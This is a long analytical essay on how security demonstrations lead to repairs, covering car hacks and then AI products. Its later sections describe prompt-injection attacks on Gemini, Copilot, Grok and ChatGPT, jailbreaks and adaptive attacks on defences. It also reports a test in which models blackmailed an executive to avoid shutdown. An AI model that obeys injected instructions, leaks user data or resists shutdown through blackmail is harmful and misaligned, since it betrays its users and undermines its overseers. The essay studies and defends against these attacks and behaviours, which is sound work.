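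A failed demonstration can become better known after a later one succeeds. Butler and Gallagher listed the older session-hijacking tools to explain why they had released Firesheep, and WIRED published the full General Motors story two months after the Jeep recall. If no later demonstration succeeded, there may be no such account of the failure.

The same bias affects the column on visible harm. A layman could see the harm in 12 cases, and only four of those led to action within a year, compared with five of the eight cases where the harm was not visible to a layman. A dramatic film can become famous even if nothing follows, whereas a technical report with no pictures usually makes the news only if a recall follows, so these figures don't show that dull demonstrations work better.

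The cases compared here also leave out quiet repairs. GAO credited makers with identifying the problem in 96% of device recalls. Some of those recalls may have started with a private warning from a researcher, but GAO's categories do not separate them. A fairer sample would include every demonstration at one conference, including the unremarkable ones, and follow each product for several years.

### Which conditions the cases can separate

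An identifiable maker looks close to necessary for action within a year. All nine successes had one, while the four cases without one led at most to partial action. The supplier also had to be able to afford the fix, but the fix did not have to be ready at the time of the demonstration, since St. Jude needed more than four months to release its patch. Over longer periods, neither an identifiable maker nor an affordable fix is strictly necessary, because most of the web eventually adopted encryption and India eventually paid for its printers.

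Legal power looks helpful, but VeriSign's response suggests it isn't necessary. It seems to help most when the official who holds it did not choose the product and has a deadline, such as an election. Visible harm may help get an official's attention, as it probably did with the insulin pump app, but it was not enough in the GPS and SS7 cases.

None of the four cases that lacked a single maker had an authority with full power to order a repair, so the cases cannot show whether a strong regulator could make up for that lack. The EU's rule on checking Galileo's signed data in truck tachographs suggests that one might, because it applied to an industry in which no single company could have supplied the fix. But the EU was guarding against false records, not responding to a staged attack.

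## What the fixes closed and what they left open

The Jeep counts as a success in that comparison because FCA US acted within a year. The recall looks less complete judged by what an attacker could still do. It closed the route that Miller and Valasek had used, but the car's internal network still accepted any message in the right format.

### The Jeep, layer by layer

The attack had passed through three layers, and the repairs of 2015 changed only the first two.

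| Layer | Change in 2015 | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint's network | Sprint blocked the port used in the attack, even between cars on the same cell tower | Attacks on unpatched cars from close by, over Wi-Fi or through a small private cell station |
| Radio software | The patch made the radio refuse incoming connections | Attacks that did not go through the radio |
| Internal network | None | False messages from any computer that an intruder controlled |

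Miller and Valasek (IOActive, 2015) scanned the radio and found eight open ports before the patch and none after. They did not study the patch in depth, so it is unclear whether it also made the radio's second chip check where new software came from.

NHTSA investigated whether the remedy worked and whether the recalled cars had other flaws. Outside testers did find more flaws, which Sprint or FCA US then fixed, according to the agency's closing summary in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*. NHTSA concluded in January 2016 that the remedies appeared to have worked. It also reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the WIRED article. Most of the reports concerned equipment such as the radio or air conditioning, and the agency could not confirm that hackers had caused any of the problems.

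The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that nobody had tried. Miller wrote that the attack left almost no traces. He and Valasek had attacked their Jeep hundreds of times, and it never reported a problem to the company.

### Harman's radios in other cars

Harman had supplied similar radios for Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen cars. Krisher (2016) reported that NHTSA found safety systems in those cars would stop the hackers. Audi kept its wireless services on separate hardware and divided the car's systems into groups with a gateway between them, according to *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking*. An intruder who took over the radio would still have had to get past the gateway.

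FCA US and Audi used the same supplier, which makes the comparison useful. FCA US had to close each entry point as someone found it, while Audi's design put another barrier behind the entry point. But a barrier does little good if an intruder can rewrite its software. The Jeep also had a barrier, the second chip in its radio, and Miller and Valasek reprogrammed it.

The passages quoted in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* (Hackett, 2016) show that NHTSA reached its conclusion from technical information. The agency did not report attacking an Audi. Two researchers at the Dutch security company Computest came closer to a real test in 2018, when they broke into the Harman-made systems of a Volkswagen Golf and an Audi A3 over Wi-Fi. A gateway separated those systems from the brakes, and the researchers did not try to break it. Their work supports NHTSA's view that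 the partition added protection, but it does not show how much.

### The 2016 retest

Miller and Valasek returned to the same Jeep in August 2016, this time with a laptop plugged into a port under the dashboard. The year before, they could silence the computer that sent the genuine steering messages, but only at low speed. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep’s Steering, Brakes, Acceleration*, they had now found a way around that limit and could turn the steering wheel at high speed. They also made the car accelerate, using a different method. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) describes a turn hard enough to leave skid marks.

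FCA US replied that the attack needed a computer inside the car and that the researchers had found no new remote way in. In its full statement, which appears in Techaeris' *If car hacking is in our future, it could be very bad* (2016), the company added that someone seemed to have restored an older version of the Jeep's software. The researchers said they had used the patched Jeep, according to eeNews Europe's *New Jeep hack proves cars still exposed*. This dispute matters less than it seems, because the laptop bypassed the radio that the patch protected. FCA US argued that the latest software would probably have prevented an attack through the USB port, but the researchers had used a different port.

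The company was right that this was not another remote hack. The security journalist Violet Blue, quoted in Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016), went further and said there was no public danger if the victim had to consent throughout. But the need for physical access protects drivers less than it seems to, because US law requires cars to have a diagnostic port and insurers give drivers wireless devices to plug into it. Savage's team had already taken over cars through one of these devices, and FCA US itself warned that some of them had "little or no security".

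The retest is best understood as a measure of how much harm the next remote flaw could allow. Anyone who found a new one could have combined it with the 2016 technique to turn the wheel at highway speed. Miller and Valasek pointed out that an attacker who had kept the 2015 remote flaw secret could have done the same.

From about 2018, FCA US fitted new models with a security gateway that blocks most commands from the dashboard port unless the diagnostic tool is authorized. This is much closer to an architectural fix, but it did not protect the 1.4 million recalled cars.

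### Rules for new designs

GAO interviewed 32 carmakers, suppliers and experts for *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), and 22 of them favoured keeping safety-critical systems on a separate network as far as possible. Some cautioned that complete separation is often impractical because the networks need to exchange some information. Encrypting messages and checking who sent them would also help, but carmakers generally cannot add these protections to existing cars. They have to include them when they design a model, which takes about five years.

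Cars also stay on the road for a long time. GAO cited a 2009 survey in which about 39% of household vehicles were more than ten years old. If a maker had started a redesign just after the Jeep hack, the first redesigned cars would have gone on sale around 2020. If the mix of ages stayed the same, about 39% of cars would still predate that design in 2030.

In October 2016, NHTSA published voluntary guidance that recommended several layers of protection, including isolated networks and limits on who can change a car's software. The 2022 revision was also voluntary. The agency had told GAO that it would decide no earlier than 2018 whether binding rules were needed.

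Other countries made security a condition of sale. UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, requires a carmaker to show an approval authority that it manages security risks throughout a car's life, including risks from suppliers. The maker must then assess and test each new type of vehicle. The European Union applied the rule to new types in July 2022 and to all new cars two years later. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, sets out an engineering process that makers can use to meet the regulation. Neither document prescribes a network design, so a maker could follow both and still choose a poor one.

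Regulation 155 has affected what carmakers sell. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan from the EU market in 2024 because updating its electronics to comply would have cost too much. A voluntary guideline would probably not have led to that. But the withdrawal shows only that the rule is expensive to meet with an old design, and it is much harder to find out whether newer cars resist attack.

### Control through the maker's own website

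Researchers have since found a way to control cars even if their networks are partitioned. Many owners can unlock or start their cars with a phone app. The app contacts the maker's servers, which send the command to the car. An intruder who controls an account on those servers can send the same command, and the car will obey because it comes from the maker's servers.

Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* reported that he and his colleagues could remotely unlock and start cars from Kia, Honda, Nissan and two other brands using only the vehicle identification number. In June 2024 they found new flaws at Kia. This time they needed only a licence plate and, according to Curry's *Hacking Kia*, about 30 seconds. Kia had fixed the flaws by mid-August, according to SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*.

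That November, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a staff portal at Subaru. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, the portal gave them control of the company's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and access to a year of each car's location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours, Security Affairs reported. A 2025 DEF CON conference talk, listed in InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, described similar access through another carmaker's dealer platform, where an attacker needed only the owner's name.

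The most recent case shows how a narrow fix can take the place of a wider one. In *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, Shah (2026) describes how he and Curry examined an unnamed carmaker in July 2026 and found administrator passwords in code that its website sent to every visitor. The company had put heavy filters in front of its identity system, which decides who may control which car, but had left the system reachable from the internet. Shah and Curry found a way around the filters. Shah called such filters "bandaids" and suspected that the company knew how weak the system was. Tom's Hardware reported in November, in *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, that the flaws had affected two carmakers, which had patched them.

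These attacks are less dangerous than the Jeep hack. The researchers could unlock, start and track cars, which could help a thief or a stalker, but they did not report steering one or disabling its brakes. The flaws were also easier to fix because the makers could change their own servers without involving owners. Kia's second set of flaws suggests that fixing them one at a time has not removed the underlying weakness.

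It is harder to say how common such flaws are. McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reported on Swedish research that traced more than a third of connected-car software vulnerabilities to outside apps, websites and cloud services. Researchers may find so many partly because websites are easier to examine, whereas an attack on a car's internal network requires a car and months of work. Shah says his own background is in web systems. Short-range attacks also remain possible. In July 2026, DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, reported a flaw affecting Honda, Toyota and Jeep models.

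None of this is a fair test of Regulation 155. The regulation lists attacks on carmakers' servers among the threats they must consider, so it covers flaws like Subaru's. But the same servers control many cars that authorities approved before the regulation applied, and the United States does not use it. A better test would compare attacks on similar models designed before and after 2022.

### Why narrow fixes win

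A narrow fix is usually quick and cheap, and anyone can check it. The scan that confirmed the Jeep patch took less than three seconds. No comparable test can prove that a whole network is secure, so a company that pays for a redesign has much less evidence that it worked. In GAO's interviews, 13 of the 32 participants named cost as a challenge, and 15 named poor communication between carmakers and their suppliers.

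The regulator's definition of the defect also made a narrow fix easier to defend. In its letter to FCA US, NHTSA (2015) defined the alleged defect as unauthorised access to the vehicle's control systems resulting from software vulnerabilities. Once the company had closed the known ways in, it could reasonably argue that the defect was gone, even though the internal network had not changed.

A demonstration also narrows the question to whether the same attack still works, because everyone can check that. The demonstrators who forged a certificate in 2008 had warned about MD5 in general, but the urgent repair covered only the use they had shown. The web's certificate authorities stopped using MD5, while Microsoft kept it in a little-known licensing service. In 2012, researchers discovered that the spying program Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature and pass itself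 off as a Windows update.

There is still a strong case for doing the narrow repair first. Sprint's block protected cars within days, while a redesign would have left those cars exposed until they were scrapped. A stopgap can also last until a better replacement arrives. RapidSSL's switch from MD5 to SHA-1 only replaced one ageing hash function with another, but researchers did not publish a SHA-1 collision until 2017, by which time the main browsers were already rejecting certificates that used it. The danger is that a stopgap fails unnoticed, as GM's network block did, or removes the pressure for a better fix.

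### Asking for the wider repair

A demonstrator can improve the odds of a wider repair by describing the underlying weakness as well as the route in. The Jeep ran new software and acted on messages without checking their source. Keen Security Lab's attack on a Tesla Model S in September 2016 exposed the same weakness. *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017) describes entering by Wi-Fi or the cellular network and then taking over the gateway in front of the car's controls. Tesla responded by making the gateway check a digital signature on new software, which blocks unsigned code whichever way it arrives. Keen took control of a Tesla again in 2017, so the wider repair needed retesting too.

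Courts and regulators can also require the property. Germany's constitutional court did this when it ruled that voters must be able to check an election without expert knowledge. Web browsers did something similar by making HTTPS the default, an architectural fix that works against any eavesdropping tool.

The questions in NHTSA's letter are a good model. The agency asked FCA US for its threat analyses of both the original design and the remedy. It also asked how the cars detected and recorded attacks, and how the radio checked that new software came from an authorised source. But NHTSA only asked for information. Before closing the file, it could also have asked the company to commit to checking the source of new software in its next models.

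The power to refuse new products suits this better than a recall, because the maker can still change the design. The FDA now has that power over medical devices, and authorities that apply Regulation 155 have it over cars. An authority could accept a narrow fix for products already in use, set a date after which it will not approve the old design, and have independent researchers attack both the fix and the new design. California came close to this in 2007 with the conditions it set for keeping touchscreen voting machines.

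## Attacks demonstrated on AI products and the repairs that followed

Carmakers often settled for narrow fixes because a redesign could not reach cars already on the road. AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run mostly on their makers' servers, so the makers can update them for every user at once. In most documented cases since 2024, makers blocked the demonstrated attack within months, but the weakness behind the attacks remains.

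### Instructions hidden in a pancake recipe

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its user. For example, someone who publishes a pancake recipe online might add a line telling any AI that reads the page to finish with a poem about ducks. A user who asks an assistant to summarise the page would then get a summary of the recipe, followed by the poem.

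The trick works because a language model receives the maker's rules, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text, and computes its answer from all of it. Makers mark where each part begins and train the model to ignore commands in the web page, but this training only makes the model less likely to follow them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this with attacks that slip commands into a database. Programmers can stop those by strictly checking the form of the input, but ordinary language has no fixed form to check. The Jeep's internal network had a similar flaw.

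A prompt injection that only makes an assistant write an unwanted poem does no harm. Prompt injection became dangerous when developers turned assistants into agents, which can read a user's email, open files and operate other software.

### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

In August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate devices in someone's home. They hid instructions in the invitation's title, which entered the conversation when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. When the user then thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights. Other attacks deleted appointments or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

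To prevent one part of Gemini from misusing another, Google had blocked the agent that reads the calendar from starting the agent that controls the home. But the calendar agent passed the hidden instructions, along with its answers, to a central model that could start the home agent.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices. Some calendar settings block invitations from strangers, and the attack could open the windows only because the home had connected them to Google's system. Still, the attack needed no special equipment, and an attacker could send the same invitation to many people.

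Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks on 22 February 2025 through Google's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Google asked for 90 days to respond, and they agreed. In a statement dated 26 June, Google said it had added confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It described this as an effort to "accelerate the mitigation", so some of the work may already have been under way. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

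The researchers hoped their paper would change attitudes to AI security as the Jeep hack had changed attitudes to car security. Both demonstrations targeted a named product and had physical effects. But Google made its changes before publication, and users did not have to install anything. Google also tested the new defences itself. The researchers estimated, without retesting, that such measures could reduce the risk to between "very low" and "medium" on their own scale.

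### EchoLeak and the other Copilot leaks

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and their organisation's files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential information from it by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with genuine documents and follow the instructions hidden inside. Copilot then put confidential data into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

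Aim Security got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites. It reported the flaw, called EchoLeak, privately, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June, and Microsoft knew of no real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

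According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began filtering outside content to remove the kinds of links and images used in the attack. This was a narrow fix. Microsoft also reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside email in some situations, which is a more fundamental fix but means that Copilot cannot answer questions about that email.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, that could send out the contents of a user's inbox if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in August 2026 the security company Varonis revealed another chain of flaws that made Copilot leak sensitive data, which Microsoft also patched on its servers. These cases show that closing one route left others, but not that the EchoLeak patch failed, because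 the attacks differed and Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several products.

### Grok and the missing patch

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published an attack on Grok, xAI's AI assistant. If a user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing the attacker's encrypted instructions, Grok could send the user's name, approximate location and chat history to the attacker. Safety filters could not read the instructions, but Grok could decrypt them, as SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains.

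The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) reports that Adversa AI notified xAI of the attack on 3 June and could still repeat it on 19 August. The attack succeeded in about 40% of some 20 attempts, which is too few for a precise rate. Adversa AI sells AI security services, so it had a commercial interest in the publicity.

### Faster than cars, but seldom deeper

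The table also lists ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account.

| Product | Found or reported | Repaired | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, link attack | February 2024 | July 2024 | About 5 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
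| Gemini, calendar invitations | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | About 4 months at most |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Grok, encrypted instructions | 3 June 2026 | Not by 19 August 2026 | At least 11 weeks |

All four repairs took about five months or less, but Grok still had no fix when Adversa AI last checked. The Jeep's maker released its patch nine months after the researchers' first report, GM took nearly five years, and Medtronic took almost eight years to recall its insulin pumps. The AI makers also avoided the slow last stage, in which owners install an update from a USB stick or patients visit a clinic.

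Four months is still a long time to change software on one's own servers. Subaru closed the hole in its staff portal within 24 hours. The AI makers probably needed the time to find a fix that blocked the attack but still let the assistant read email, which is what customers use it for.

At least three of the repairs came before the public demonstration, so news coverage of it cannot have caused them. A private report and the prospect of publication were apparently enough to get Google and Microsoft to act, but they did not get a patch from xAI in 11 weeks, although it too could change its product centrally.

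### Retests by attackers who adapt

Makers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can reword the instructions and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but in the retest most failed more than 90% of the time.

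One defence, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text and tells the model to give it more attention. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist injected instructions, but adaptive attacks raised its failure rate from 2% to 96%. Separate programs that screen for attacks did little better. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the best automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

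Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing screening programs, showed them the program's score after each attempt. An attacker who sends a single email to a stranger has neither advantage, but can open an account and practice the attack first.

Newer models resist indirect prompt injection better than older ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Anthropic's Claude.

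Google DeepMind then replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave the agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

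| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study. When weaker models attacked, Argon withstood 150 attempts in nearly every scenario. A defence can therefore look almost perfect until it is tested against a better attacker, and each new model may be a better attacker.

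The figures overstate the danger to Gemini's users. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the extra defences that protect Gemini in Google's products, and their hidden instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading. A model that follows such instructions might not follow one to steal a password. In a smaller test with the extra defences on, a different attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with only 25 attempts at each.

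The open-weight results are more worrying because nobody can repair those models centrally. A maker can release a better version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it.

### CaMeL and the price of separation

In June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). An architectural fix would have to stop untrusted text from controlling what an agent does, even when the text fools the model.

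CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and elsewhere, attempts this by dividing the work. One model sees the user's request but not the outside material, and writes a plan as a short computer program. A second model reads the outside material and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an address, but cannot take any action. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before each action. An email could still supply a false date, but could not add a step that opens the windows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it with a model the company does not control.

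How many tasks a defended agent can complete depends heavily on how strict the rules are. CaMeL originally completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). But in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL against a newer kind of attack and found a much larger drop.

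Choi and colleagues made coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run an attacker's commands by disguising false information as trusted information. An attacker can, for example, lay out part of an email so that it looks like a second email from a colleague. The attack does not give the agent an instruction, and the agent still does what the user asked, but with the wrong facts. The three companies acknowledged the reports.

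| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random labels on data fields | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 36.5% | 0% |

CaMeL's strictest setting also tracks indirect influence, such as a choice the agent makes because of something it read in an email. This setting stopped every attack but also blocked more than half of the tasks the agent could otherwise finish. On the normal setting, 23.1% of attacks got through, partly because of a programming error that Choi and colleagues reported to CaMeL's developers. Some loss of usefulness is hard to avoid because users sometimes want outside text to decide what the agent does, as when they tell it to do whatever the plumber's email says.

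Random labels take less work to add, but they only partly solve the problem. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser gives each button on a web page an unpredictable code, which defeated an attack that made Anthropic's Claude in Chrome click the wrong button. Claude asked the user for permission first but did not say which button it was about to click. The confirmations Google added to Gemini will likewise protect users only if they describe the action accurately.

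Ordinary software can also protect specific secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter that checked the model's answers before delivery leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when the developer knows exactly what must stay secret, which is rarely true of a person's whole inbox.

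In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The flaw had nothing to do with how the model reads text, and Anthropic could block the attack by checking whether the click was real.

### Permission to test

Researchers who test an AI assistant usually have to do so on the maker's servers, through an account that the maker can close, whereas Miller and Valasek could buy a Jeep and attack it in private. Terms of use may also forbid the techniques AI researchers need. In March 2024, several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts over good-faith testing.

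A bug bounty offers some of this protection for the kinds of flaw it covers. Google's bounty gave Nassi and colleagues a way to report their attacks and led to a meeting with the company. But a bounty cannot guarantee a repair. Adversa AI also reported the Grok flaw through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for other firms, and was still waiting in August.

US copyright law gives researchers little help. The exemption for good-faith security research does not override a company's terms of use. In October 2024, the Copyright Office advised against a separate exemption for testing generative AI. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts and online services, which permission to bypass digital locks would not change. This was a reasonable reading of the law, but it left the researchers' problem unsolved. The next regular set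 of exemptions is due in October 2027.

Organised competitions avoid some of these difficulties because participants have permission to attack. Dziemian and colleagues say they shared the successful attacks with the makers concerned and the full data with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Keeping attacks private makes them harder to misuse but also harder to retest. Kurakin and colleagues found that most researchers had not released their attack programs, so outsiders could not simply rerun them on new models.

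## Demonstrations of dangerous AI capability and behaviour, and who can act on them

Prompt injection lets an outsider misuse someone else's AI assistant, while other demonstrations show that the model itself can be dangerous. Since 2025, demonstrations of dangerous models have led to hundreds of repairs in other companies' software, and one led to two models being withdrawn from all customers, but none led to the dangerous skill being removed from a model.

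A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get it to, and its behaviour is what it tends to do in a given situation. Similarly, a locksmith can open most front doors, but few people worry about this because locksmiths rarely burgle houses.

Neither kind of hazard has an obvious patch. A programmer can correct a faulty password check by changing a few lines of code, whereas a model's skills are spread across billions of numbers set during training. Software owners and thieves can also use the same skill to find flaws. The maker can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or put filters around it, but the skill remains. Further training can make bad behaviour rarer in the situations the maker tests, but it cannot guarantee what the model will do in others.

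### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 79%.

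Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and real emails seldom put the threat of replacement and the means of blackmail so close together. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This difference makes the results harder to apply to real offices, but it also means a low rate in a test may be falsely reassuring.

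Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, according to its account of the study, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). It published the code so others could repeat the tests, and later published research on how it reduced this behaviour in Claude. No regulator is known to have ordered a change. A better score on the original scenario would show improvement only on that scenario, so a useful retest would need situations that Anthropic had not used in training.

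### Claude Mythos Preview and other people's software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

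Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many companies reuse. The table gives the results for flaws the model rated high or critical. The last two rows also use human ratings where available.

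| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | About 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

Only about 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought there were some patches it didn't know about. But several maintainers, who are often volunteers, said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic later gradually shifted its support from finding flaws towards getting them fixed.

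The causal link is unusually clear because the maintainers couldn't repair a flaw until they knew about it. Someone else might have found some of the flaws eventually, but probably not so many so soon. The repairs were all to other people's software, and Mythos Preview itself remained as dangerous as before. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company yet had strong enough safeguards to release such a model safely, but it released one with new safeguards less than three weeks later.

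### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, but had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that blocked requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past such safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

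On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the new safeguards, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The classifier was a narrow fix, and it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending software.

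Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the withdrawal took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its reasons. Officials may have worried more about what a better jailbreak could extract from the model than about what the Amazon researchers had obtained.

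Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so the order very probably caused the repair, or at least sped it up. It is less certain that the jailbreak alone caused the order. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was singling out the company.

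### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a much harder network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

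GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

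A real attack could be harder, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the models had no human help and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's head said the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model later that month, about two weeks before AISI published its results, and rated it "Critical" for cyber risk. It is unclear whether the test influenced the rating, which OpenAI uses for models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had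 strengthened its safeguards before releasing the first Astra model, which refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

No authority is known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw either model, whereas the government restricted Fable 5 after a much less impressive demonstration. One possible reason is that the Amazon researchers had defeated safeguards on a product already in public use, while AISI had tested models without safeguards. But the contrast also suggests that the response did not depend mainly on how severe the demonstrated hazard was.

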